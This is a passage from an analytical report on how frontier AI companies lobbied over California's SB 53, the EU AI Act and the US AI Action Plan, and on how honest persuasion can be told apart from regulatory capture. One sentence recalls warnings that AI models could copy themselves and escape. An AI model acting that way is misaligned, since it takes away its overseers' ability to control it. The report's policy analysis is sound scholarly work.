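| SB 53, as signed in September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as agreed with Hochul | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
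| Anthropic's draft (2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

Amodei says Anthropic contributed to SB 53, so when the company cites California law as an outside standard, it is partly citing a text it helped to shape. The evidence doesn't show that Anthropic put the number into California law so that it could cite it in Washington. No known public document shows who proposed either figure, and the main late change, from 100 people to 50, made the law stricter.

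The bigger problem is that Anthropic's draft uses the numbers from SB 53 for a different purpose. In SB 53, they define the dangers that a company's safety framework has to cover. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and if a company misjudges it, the immediate result is a gap in that document. In Anthropic's draft, the same numbers limit an emergency power, and the risk has to be foreseeable and imminent. They can be far too high for that purpose even if they are reasonable for planning.

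Suppose a model would help criminals carry out ten separate cyberattacks, each causing $200 million of damage. The total is $2 billion, but no single attack comes near $1 billion. California's law counts each incident separately, and if the draft copied that too, the government could not have blocked the model over these attacks.

Mowshowitz thought the balance of political power had changed since California's legislators settled on their compromise, partly because the Hugging Face break-in had given everyone a real case to argue about. Cimino accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

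### Amodei's account of the draft

Cimino said in October that federal policymakers wanted to see what Anthropic's framework would look like as a bill. Amodei also said in December that some congressional offices had asked for text. Neither named an office, and both work for Anthropic, so their accounts count as one source. The claim is still quite believable, because short-staffed legislators often ask interest groups for wording.

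EconoTimes reported that Amodei's team had exceeded its task, but in the fuller, translated version of his post, he says that the mistakes were ultimately his responsibility. He says he told the team to go ahead because he wanted to show that Anthropic was serious about its public proposals. The two mistakes he named were that the staff packaged the language as something that looked like a complete bill and that its preemption was too broad.

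Amodei said he hadn't read the text because it wasn't a major push to pass a law. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington, as he had with SB 1047. The contrast is believable, but it doesn't make the draft harmless, because a congressional office that received it could have introduced it whether or not he had read it.

Amodei's claim that the text was meant to match Anthropic's public framework is harder to accept, because the June framework had suggested licensing evaluators and the draft did not. This omission was one of the critics' main complaints, and Amodei doesn't explain it in his post.

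He also said that Anthropic might not write legislative text again and might instead offer legislators an informal framework to take ideas from. The company would decide whether to support a bill or seek to amend it based on how well it matched the proposals in his November essay. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes those proposals as the latest in a series that has been received coolly outside the company.

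### How the FRONTIER Act changed

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to the December comparison by Hashim, Irwin and Ford. The bill would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, though it still sets no binding federal safety standards. LawAI had asked for narrower preemption and stronger federal powers in June, so on these points the bill moved towards the outside critics and away from Anthropic's draft. That doesn't prove that LawAI persuaded Trahan, because many groups wanted the same changes after a summer of incidents.

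Anthropic moved in the same direction. Its October draft would have overridden the main state laws on frontier AI. Cimino had called for preemption to be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and promised to revise the wording, and by December Amodei was saying that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could build on. On preemption, the critics seem to have had more influence on Anthropic's position than the company had on the bill.

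## Did companies ask for the same things in submissions and private papers as in public?

Anthropic circulated a bill in Congress in 2026 that left out the licensing of evaluators, which the company had publicly suggested that June. In June 2023, while Altman was touring the world calling for AI regulation, TIME revealed that OpenAI had privately asked European officials to narrow the AI Act.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

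In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels. According to the Commission's record, they were worried that the AI Act would class general-purpose AI systems as high-risk, which brings strict duties such as human oversight. In September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper with suggested wording. TIME first made the paper public alongside *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a report based on freedom of information requests.

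OpenAI asked for a conditional exemption, not a blanket one. A draft of the Act already exempted a general-purpose system if its provider ruled out high-risk uses in the instructions. But the provider lost the exemption if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI argued, reasonably, that this gave companies a reason not to look for misuse. It proposed that a provider should keep the exemption if it ruled out high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. OpenAI said it was already taking precautions of this kind, so the conditions would have required little extra work.

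| OpenAI's request (September 2022) | AI Act as enacted (June 2024) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | They aren't, but developers of general-purpose models have a separate set of duties | Partly adopted |
| Drop a proposal to class systems as high-risk if their text could pass for human writing, and rely on disclosure rules | No such category; companies must mark AI-generated content | Adopted |
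| In education and employment, cover only uses with a material effect on a person's opportunities | A listed use can escape the label if it doesn't materially influence a decision | Mostly adopted |
| Let companies make safety improvements without a new assessment | No general exemption for safety improvements | Refused |
| Make it easy to add new high-risk uses and remove safe ones | The Commission can do both without a new law | Adopted |

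As examples for its third request, OpenAI said the high-risk label shouldn't cover software that drafts a job advertisement or exam questions for a person to edit. The European Commission's *Article 6* page, which reproduces the final rule, lists exemptions for narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work, which would probably cover both examples. The legislators added limits that OpenAI hadn't proposed. A system on the high-risk list that profiles people always keeps the label, and a company that claims an exemption has to document its reasoning and register the system.

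Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". Chander was talking about the version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023, and negotiations continued for another six months. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page acknowledges that the final Act requires the company to publish summaries of the content it uses to train its models. The company must also evaluate its most powerful models and report serious incidents, and it had not asked for any of these requirements in 2022.

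The release of ChatGPT, two months after OpenAI sent the white paper, is probably the main reason the rules changed so much. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that the popularity of systems like ChatGPT surprised EU legislators. The legislators ended up writing separate rules for the models behind these systems, an approach OpenAI told TIME it supported. OpenAI therefore avoided the label it had opposed, but its lobbying is only one possible explanation.

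### What Altman was saying in public

OpenAI sent the white paper eight months before Altman proposed licensing to the US Senate. He was fairly open about disliking the European law. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of it and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply. He soon said the company had no plans to leave. Anyone following the news could tell that OpenAI wanted changes, but not which clauses it objected to or what wording it had offered.

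The two positions also conflict less than they appear to, because Altman wanted licences for systems far more capable than GPT-4, whereas the white paper was about GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E. A company can consistently want strict rules for future models and light ones for its current products, although this position has no short-term downside for the company.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, made a better criticism when he said that OpenAI boasted about its safety practices but objected when legislators wanted to make them a legal minimum. OpenAI had offered to put some of those practices into the Act, but as conditions for avoiding the stricter rules. It told TIME that it had sent the paper at policymakers' request.

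### Mistral, the larger firms and the code of practice

Other companies lobbied against parts of the Act more openly. In November 2023, with negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. Press reports named two start-ups, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, as important influences. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, publicly took much the same position, arguing that the Act should regulate products rather than the underlying models.

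Mistral also had unusually good access to the French government. Cédric O, who advised the company and owned shares in it, had been France's digital minister until 2022. Mistral probably influenced the government's position, but the government also had its own reasons to protect a promising national company. Mistral still lost the main argument, because the December 2023 deal kept binding rules for models, with lighter rules for many open models and the heaviest for models above the compute threshold.

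In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. Some members of the European Parliament were angry, because they had heard that lighter rules would help European companies compete with large American ones. The investment came 11 weeks after the deal on the AI Act and doesn't show that Microsoft was behind Mistral's lobbying. Microsoft and Google had lobbied separately, arguing that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses, not on those that build general-purpose systems.

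In the formal process, the Commission received 303 contributions on its original proposal in 2021, according to *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (Goanta, Aletras and colleagues, 2023). Businesses sent 28% of them and business associations another 24%, compared with 17% from non-governmental organisations and 6% from academic institutions.

Companies lobbied again over the code of practice. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that the officials running the process had invited model developers to workshops closed to most other participants. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called an early draft a step in the wrong direction, and Meta said the code went beyond the Act.

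The first draft of the code listed six dangers that developers would have to assess, and the final version listed four. The drafters removed large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. Companies wanted a shorter code, so they may have influenced these cuts, but the published drafts don't show who asked for them. Google signed the final version despite its complaints, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

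By then OpenAI was criticising European regulation in public. According to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, used the company's *EU Economic Blueprint* to call on the EU to "reset and rethink" its approach. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The Commission refused, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect that August. A year later the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The delay mainly helped companies that sell or use AI for purposes such as recruitment.

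### Three filings and the AI Action Plan

On 23 January 2025, Trump ordered his staff to write an AI action plan. The government requested public comments on 6 February, according to the *Comments Received in Response to* page of NITRD, the federal office that collected them. More than 8,000 submissions had come in by late March, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*.

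The three labs published their requests as they filed them, Anthropic (2025) on 6 March and OpenAI and Google a week later. Lehane (2025), who signed OpenAI's filing, also made its central offer in an interview, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Companies would voluntarily let the government test their models in return for protection from state laws on the security of frontier models.

OpenAI's position changed between 2023 and 2025, but its 2025 filing was consistent with Altman's public testimony that year. In 2023 Altman had asked for an agency that could take away a developer's licence. In its March 2025 filing, OpenAI asked for cooperation on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and named SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed, as the kind of state law to override. Eight weeks later, Altman called mandatory approval "disastrous" in the Senate.

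The table compares some of the companies' main requests with the plan that the White House published in July.

| Company | Request (March 2025) | Action Plan (July 2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google | Override state AI laws | Steer federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules | Changed |
| OpenAI and Google | Protect the use of copyrighted material for training | Nothing | Ignored |
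| OpenAI | Exempt AI infrastructure from some environmental reviews | New exemptions for data centres | Adopted |
| OpenAI | Check foreign models for back doors and malign influence | A task for CAISI, the government's testing centre | Adopted |
| Anthropic | Build up government testing for national security risks | More evaluations, led by CAISI | Adopted |
| Anthropic | Require developers to test for critical security risks, if evidence shows that models pose them | No such duty | Ignored |
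| Anthropic | Build 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 | Faster permits, but no such target | Changed |
| Anthropic | Restrict sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip | Stronger enforcement of chip controls, but nothing on the H20 | Ignored |
| Google | "Balanced" export controls that leave room for global business | Exports to allies, with stronger enforcement against China | Changed |
| Google | American leadership in international standards bodies | The same, with an emphasis on countering China | Adopted |

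The table draws on four sources for Google's requests, which are Wiggers's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025), MLex's *Google seeks AI investment, adoption from US government* (2025), Maginative's *Google Pushes for Pro-Innovation AI Policy* and Dinesh's *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*.

The companies sometimes wanted opposite things. The Biden-era Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers and set tighter limits on AI chips for the lower ones. OpenAI wanted to move more countries into the top tier. Anthropic wanted to tighten the rule, because buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million, without review. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

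The administration briefly adopted Anthropic's position on the H20, restricting the chip in April 2025, but reversed itself shortly before it published America's AI Action Plan. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic objected to the reversal and wished the plan had done more on transparency requirements, but wrote that many of the recommendations reflected the company's March filing.

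The post is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Its list of the plan's recommendations includes an item on removing obstacles to government use of AI that repeats 12 consecutive words from Anthropic's filing. A reader who mistook the list for the plan's wording would wrongly conclude that the White House had copied the company.

### Did the filings shape the plan?

Dinesh, a Georgetown University student, compared the companies' filings with the plan and concluded that the similarities "should not be attributed to coincidence". The argument relies partly on agencies' legal duty to consider public comments when they write regulations, which doesn't apply to the plan because it isn't a regulation. Dinesh also treats the funding provision as an override of state laws in practice, although OpenAI noted in its filing that an override would need an act of Congress.

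Dinesh's best example is Meta's request for a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centres, which the plan told officials to look into. That makes copying plausible, though with thousands of submissions another group could easily have suggested the same thing. Dinesh's argument that the plan's support for open models came from Meta is weaker. It relies on the claim that no other leading company discussed the subject, but OpenAI wrote in its filing that the country needed both open and closed models.

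OpenAI's clearest success may have come before the plan. It suggested "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute" as the industry's single "front door" to the federal government. It also wanted the government to compare American AI with adversaries' AI and check foreign models for back doors and malign influence. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into CAISI, made it the industry's main point of contact and gave it both tasks. The plan repeated both tasks in July.

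The combination is distinctive enough that some influence is likely. But "malign influence" is a standard national security phrase, and Anthropic had also asked the government to preserve the institute and test foreign models. An early draft of the June announcement would show whether officials had the idea before March.

Several other requests matched what the administration already wanted. OpenAI endorsed Trump's existing proposals for financing AI infrastructure, and Anthropic praised his efforts to expand the energy supply. When the plan included such measures, the companies got what they had asked for, but their requests may have made no difference. Copied ideas are also harder to trace because OpenAI's filing carries a notice that the government may reuse its contents "without attribution".

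### From catastrophe to China

In 2023 Altman warned senators about models that could copy themselves and escape. In his filing, Lehane mentioned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks once, in a list of examples, but repeatedly warned that China's Communist Party wants to overtake the United States by 2030. He used this threat to justify most of his main requests. He argued that state laws would help China because they were easier to enforce against American companies, and that without access to copyrighted data "the race for AI is effectively over".

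Google wrote that policymakers had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks". Anthropic kept more of its earlier emphasis on risk. It warned that its newest model was getting better at tasks relevant to biological weapons, and that DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, had answered most of Anthropic's questions about making such weapons. But it used these findings to argue for national security testing, and also recommended tighter chip controls. In its *FMF Response* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the three companies' joint body, still described its purpose as managing the most significant national security and public safety risks.

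The companies plainly wrote their filings to suit the administration, which had used the word "dominance" first. Trump used it in his January order, and officials repeated it in the February request for comments. Anthropic then wrote of strengthening "America's dominance and leadership" in its opening sentence, and OpenAI put a quotation from the order at the top of its filing.

The idea of a race with China is older. Altman wrote in the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that the world faced a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. Amodei made a similar argument that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Anthropic cites in its filing. Both wrote before Trump won the election, so they weren't simply repeating his administration's arguments.

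They weren't the first to make this argument either. A national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had warned Congress about Chinese competition in 2021. Officials and companies had been repeating the argument to each other for years. The filings can't show who started it, only which arguments the companies thought would persuade the new administration.

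### What 2,664 public comments show

In the theory of "information capture", companies submit so much technical material that officials come to depend on it and other groups can't keep up. That would make filings like these especially important. Tran and colleagues tested part of this theory by studying public comments on AI. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets, the public files in which agencies gather comments on a proposal or question, and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, duplicates and some others.

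They then used a language model to find every passage that cited a source. In a hand-labelled sample, the model found about 90% of the sentences that cited a source, and about 82% of the sentences it flagged did cite one. The researchers sorted the commenters into six groups and used a regression to compare how many citations each group made in comments of equal length. Without that adjustment, a group could look better informed just because it wrote longer comments.

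The model predicts about four citations for a business comment of typical length. Multiplying that by each group's ratio gives the other predictions, so for civil society groups:

4.01 × 2.32 ≈ 9.3 citations

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Predicted citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
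| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Businesses also relied heavily on websites, and cited research articles at an 83% lower rate. The theory that companies were using comments to overwhelm officials with studies predicts the opposite.

Businesses also did not stand out for citing their own work. Thirty-eight commenters, only ten of them businesses, made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own material. In the paper's figures, universities cite their own research far more than businesses do, although its discussion section says businesses do so most often.

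The result has some limits even for public comments. A citation count misses information that a company supplies without a source, such as its own test results, which may be what an agency most needs from the company. The researchers also excluded supporting reports attached to a comment, so even a long study would not have counted. Some businesses may leave the evidence to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms. And because the business group covers companies of all kinds, the result is weak evidence about the frontier labs in particular.

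Companies also lobby officials directly. Dinesh counted 287 lobbying reports that eight large technology companies filed on AI-related bills in 2024, including 31 from OpenAI and eight from Anthropic. American lobbying reports list the bills and the money spent, but not what the lobbyist asked for. The study of comments can't detect this influence, because requests made in meetings don't enter the docket.

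Private requests usually become public only if someone records them and someone else can obtain the record. A journalist obtained the European Commission's notes of its 2022 meeting with OpenAI. The main public evidence of OpenAI's private meetings with US senators in 2023 is Senator Blumenthal's expression of thanks.

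## What evidence separates honest persuasion from capture?

OpenAI's 2022 white paper to the European Commission shows what the company wanted, but not whether its staff thought the public would benefit. Honest persuasion and regulatory capture can look the same, because in both cases a company asks for a rule and gets it. Taking sides isn't in itself a sign of capture. Tran and colleagues distinguish "honest brokers", who widen the range of policies under discussion, from "issue advocates", who bring evidence for one policy. A company lobbying for a bill is an issue advocate, but it may believe everything it says.

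### Regulation as something an industry buys

George Stigler's 1971 article on economic regulation is the usual starting point for capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. Stigler thought that industries generally acquire regulation, which then works mainly for their benefit.

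His explanation was that companies have more reason to organise than the public does. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million consumers to five companies. Each company gains $20 million a year, enough to pay for a team of lobbyists, while each consumer loses $1 and probably never hears about the rule.

Stigler's way of testing the theory was much weaker. He proposed inferring a law's true purpose from its effects, so a licensing rule that helped big companies must have been meant to help them. But almost any rule helps somebody, and the economist Roger Noll warned that anyone who looks for winners, and for organisations that represent them, is virtually certain to find some. A retrospective in ProMarket lists five core weaknesses in Stigler's article, beginning with his tendency to overclaim.

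### A stricter standard

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for much more. Anyone who alleges capture should:

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move

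Carpenter and Moss illustrate the standard with an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the regulator would increasingly "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that Olney was only predicting what the Commission would do.

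Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases of capture, but they think false alarms are far more common. The standard is very hard to meet. They found the proof incomplete even in the case they consider closest to meeting it, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline market until Congress abolished it.

Capture can also be weak or strong. Suppose a safety law would bring the public a net benefit of $10 billion if companies had no influence on it. If their lobbying reduces the benefit to $6 billion, the capture is weak, and the public should keep the law and try to repair it. If the result is a net loss of $2 billion, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off with no law or a completely different one. People who allege capture often recommend repeal without checking which kind it is.

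In AI policy, even defining the public interest is difficult. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging it by the aims of existing statutes. That works reasonably well for an agency carrying out a law, but in most cases here the companies were trying to influence the statute itself.

### Influence without a plan

Officials may also come to share an industry's outlook without receiving anything in return. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls this cultural capture. It can happen when regulators trust people they see as members of their own group, defer to people of high status, or listen to people they know socially. He reports laboratory experiments in which participants treated people better after researchers had assigned those people high status more or less at random.

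He also tells a story from 2010, when staff setting up the new US consumer finance agency visited a large bank. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for one of the government agencies that regulated the bank.

Senator Kennedy's question to Altman about whether he would be qualified to run a federal AI agency fits Kwak's description of status. But it is weak evidence that Altman's status changed anything, since Kennedy might have asked a respected professor the same question. Kwak thought it would usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture had decided an outcome, and in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) he wrote that he "completely" conceded the problem. His theory is a good reason to limit private dinners and sponsored trips, but it can't be used to identify which AI rules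 came from them.

Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the US Federal Trade Commission, described a different mixture of motives in 1983. *Bootleggers and Baptists* uses the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support them because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they can sell more illegal liquor when the bars are shut. As a government economist reviewing regulations, Yandle had been surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules.

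People who apply the Baptists and bootleggers comparison to AI usually cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and the frontier labs as the bootleggers. This fits the 2023 licensing proposal fairly well, since Gary Marcus and Sam Altman both asked for an agency that could keep a model off the market, but it fits SB 1047 poorly, since the campaigners supported the bill while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The comparison is also less useful when the same person has both motives. Dario Amodei can believe that AI might kill people and also run a company that would gain from rules its rivals find harder to meet. Whether a Sunday closing law is good depends on how it affects drinking, even if bootleggers support it.

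### What 17 interviews can show

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts for their study of industry influence in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each. The experts were mostly American and included current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. The interviewer asked the experts what AI regulation should achieve, showed them a table of ways industries influence policy, and asked which mattered most.

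Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had already been captured. They were also less worried about Stigler's problem than about its opposite, sometimes called corrosive capture, in which companies weaken or prevent rules. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when training runs cost a billion dollars.

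The interviews also show how hard it is to agree on the public interest. The experts named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

Wei and colleagues couldn't establish companies' intent, because their interviewees were outsiders describing what they thought companies were doing. One thought that some companies sincerely put public safety first. Another, a former congressional staffer, suspected that large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors would have to pay for them too. Both could be right about different companies, or even about the same one. The researchers also report that many companies support regulation less in private than in public, but they cite press reports for this, including TIME's story about OpenAI's white paper. Their claim therefore shouldn't count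 as separate confirmation of that story.

### What 100 news articles can show

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 "mechanisms of capture", including lobbying, private meetings, hyping technology and breaking existing laws, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

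The total depends heavily on how the articles were chosen. Twenty-five were picked at random from a collection of articles about capture that experts had put together. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

| | Experts' collection | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances of a mechanism | 79 | 170 |
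| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Share of articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Share of articles with a revolving door between government and industry | 24% | 5% |

Lobbying appeared in ten of the 25 articles from the experts' collection but in only about two of the 75 from Reuters. The difference reflects what the articles cover much more than how often companies lobby, because Reuters doesn't report every lobbying meeting.

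Coding the articles also required judgment. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion, which is a reasonable way to produce a final list. But the early disagreement suggests that another team could have reached quite a different total.

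The bigger problem with using Birhane and colleagues' list to identify capture is that a mechanism can be included even if no policy changed. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, a private meeting is at most part of the evidence, and a company that breaks copyright law may not be trying to influence regulation at all. Birhane and colleagues say they weren't trying to measure how much capture there is or what causes it. Their list is a useful guide to what investigators should look for, but its 249 instances are not proven cases of capture and don't show what anyone intended.

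### Did the belief come before the business?

Intent is easier to judge from what someone wrote before they had a company to protect. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a second post a few days later, he argued that governments should regulate its development. Under his proposal, companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, and beyond a certain point they might have to work on computers disconnected from the internet and let outsiders review some of their code. He thanked several people for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese technology company Baidu.

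These posts are strong evidence that Altman did not invent the danger in 2023 to protect ChatGPT. Their proposals also resemble the capability tests and outside audits he described to senators eight years later.

But it is hard to say when Altman began to benefit from supporting regulation. He was already running Y Combinator, a leading investor in start-ups, and within three months of the posts he was proposing to start an AI lab. He had also written that regulation should ideally slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys, which would benefit a lab he considered good. Nor does his early support for regulation show that every later request was honest. He had held that belief for a decade when he told the Senate in 2025 that requiring approval before release would be disastrous.

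The test can also be unfair to people who change their minds. Someone who began to worry about AI after using GPT-4 may be just as sincere as someone who has worried since 2015.

### Did they say the same in private?

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and Altman in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit origins. The exhibits in Musk v. OpenAI include emails from before the company existed. In one from May 2015, Altman suggested to Musk that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and added that they would obviously comply with and "aggressively support all regulation". Altman did not write this for regulators, so it is better evidence of his views than a speech.

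Another email, from June 2015, is harder to interpret. The two had been considering a public letter about regulation, and Altman suggested waiting to release it until the lab was under way. He expected more people to support the letter after its release. A critic could say that he wanted to start his own lab before asking for rules. But he may have thought that a call for regulation would be more persuasive coming from someone building the technology.

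Private messages can also be written to win over the person who receives them. Musk had publicly favoured some regulatory oversight of AI since 2014, and Altman wanted Musk's money and public backing. Promising to support regulation was a good way to appeal to Musk, whether or not Altman meant it.

The exhibits do show a clear gap between public and private statements, but it concerns openness. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. A few weeks later its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman that it would be "totally OK" not to share the science once they got closer to building advanced AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed. OpenAI has since published the exchange to show that Musk knew about the plan.

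The main weakness of court exhibits is that each side picks the documents that help its case. Neither side was trying to give a full picture of what Altman thought about regulation. Most of the best-known emails also date from 2015 to 2018, before OpenAI did much lobbying. For the later period, the white paper OpenAI sent to Brussels is more relevant, though it is only one document.

### Does it cost the speaker anything?

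A company's support for a rule is more convincing if the rule would hurt the company. But the cost has to be net of any commercial gain. A company will support a rule if:

V + G > C

Suppose complying with a rule would cost a company $50 million. If the company would gain only $10 million commercially, perhaps because the rule burdens its rivals more, it will support the rule only if it values the public benefit at more than $40 million, so its support is good evidence that it cares about the public. If it would gain $80 million, it will support the rule even if it cares nothing for the public.

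Outsiders can often estimate C but rarely know G. Anthropic's call to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China cost Anthropic very little, and the restriction would have slowed some of its Chinese competitors. The national security argument may still be right, but Anthropic's support is weak evidence for it. Anthropic made a more convincing sacrifice when it held back its Mythos-class models for several months, though the account of how much of a lead it gave up comes from Amodei.

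The cost of a rule also affects a company differently once the company has paid it. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to a workplace rule on cotton dust after they had complied with it. He presumed that the expense now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss answered that inertia or broad public support could explain the rule's survival equally well. Similarly, labs that had already written safety frameworks had little to lose when California required them, so their support for that part of SB 53 is weak evidence of their motives.

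### Do disinterested experts agree?

If people with nothing to gain share a company's view of a danger, the company probably didn't make it up. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also signed it, and Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, the median respondent put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5%.

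This is good evidence that the concern is widely held but weak evidence for any particular law, because people who agree about a danger can still disagree about licensing or compute thresholds.

Finding disinterested experts is also difficult in a field where companies own much of the computing power and pay for much of the research. One AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a small group of people at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share of them had. Other experts depend on foundations with firm views about AI risk. Carpenter and Moss note that activists can also capture a regulation if they value some outcome more than the public does.

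### Would the company accept a stricter version?

A company that wants a rule for the sake of safety should be willing to discuss a tougher one. OpenAI does badly on this test. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, but in 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, which didn't require a licence. OpenAI said it preferred federal law, which would have been a good answer if it had then supported strict federal rules. Instead, it asked the Trump administration in 2025 for voluntary testing and relief from state laws.

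Anthropic's record is mixed. It asked California to weaken SB 1047, then cautiously supported the amended bill. Amodei says the company has since pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in several states, and he now wants a federal law that would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

A company's actions in the last weeks before a vote, when its support could decide the outcome, are a better test of its honesty than whether it accepts or refuses a stricter bill. It can refuse honestly, because the stricter bill may be worse, and it loses nothing by praising a bill that has no chance of passing.

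### Did the company disclose its role?

Anthropic's letter about SB 1047 was public within days, so the bill's supporters could answer it. OpenAI's white paper stayed private for nine months, and Anthropic's federal draft became public only through a leak. A company that keeps its requests secret is more likely to be asking for something it would rather not defend. But congressional offices routinely keep drafts confidential, and OpenAI said it sent its paper at policymakers' request.

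Openness does not prove good motives either. Companies often campaign openly for tariffs and subsidies that benefit them at everyone else's expense. Disclosure mainly gives other people a chance to object before the decision, whatever the company's motives are.

### Applying the tests

The table applies these tests to the main cases. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, a case does not count as capture unless a rule changed, even if the company's motives were entirely selfish.

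| Case | Suggests honest persuasion | Suggests self-interest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licensing proposal, 2023 | He had favoured regulation since 2015 | Existing models exempt; later reversal | Probably sincere at the time; no licensing law, so no capture |
| "Frontier AI" and the Bletchley agenda | Open authorship, with a warning about bias | Companies had early access to officials | Influence on the term; undecided on the agenda |
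| 10²⁶ reporting rule | Fell on the leading labs; no company known to have proposed it | Exempted every model then on sale | No good evidence of capture |
| Safety frameworks in SB 53 | Idea came from a nonprofit | Companies set their own limits and needn't stop | Mixed; possibly weak capture |
| Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 | Public; cautious support afterwards | Asked for less enforcement before any harm | Mixed |
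| OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 | Openly argued for federal rules | Did not then seek strict federal rules | Self-interest likely; undecided whether it caused the veto |
| OpenAI's white paper on the AI Act | Reasonable argument about misuse | Private; its conditions would have cost it little | Mixed; final law added duties it hadn't sought |
| OpenAI's request to override state laws, 2025 | Same position in public | Offered only voluntary testing in return | Self-interest likely; request not granted in full |
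| Anthropic's federal draft, 2026 | Stronger duties on security and containment | Private; weaker than its public proposal | Self-protection likely; not law, so no capture |

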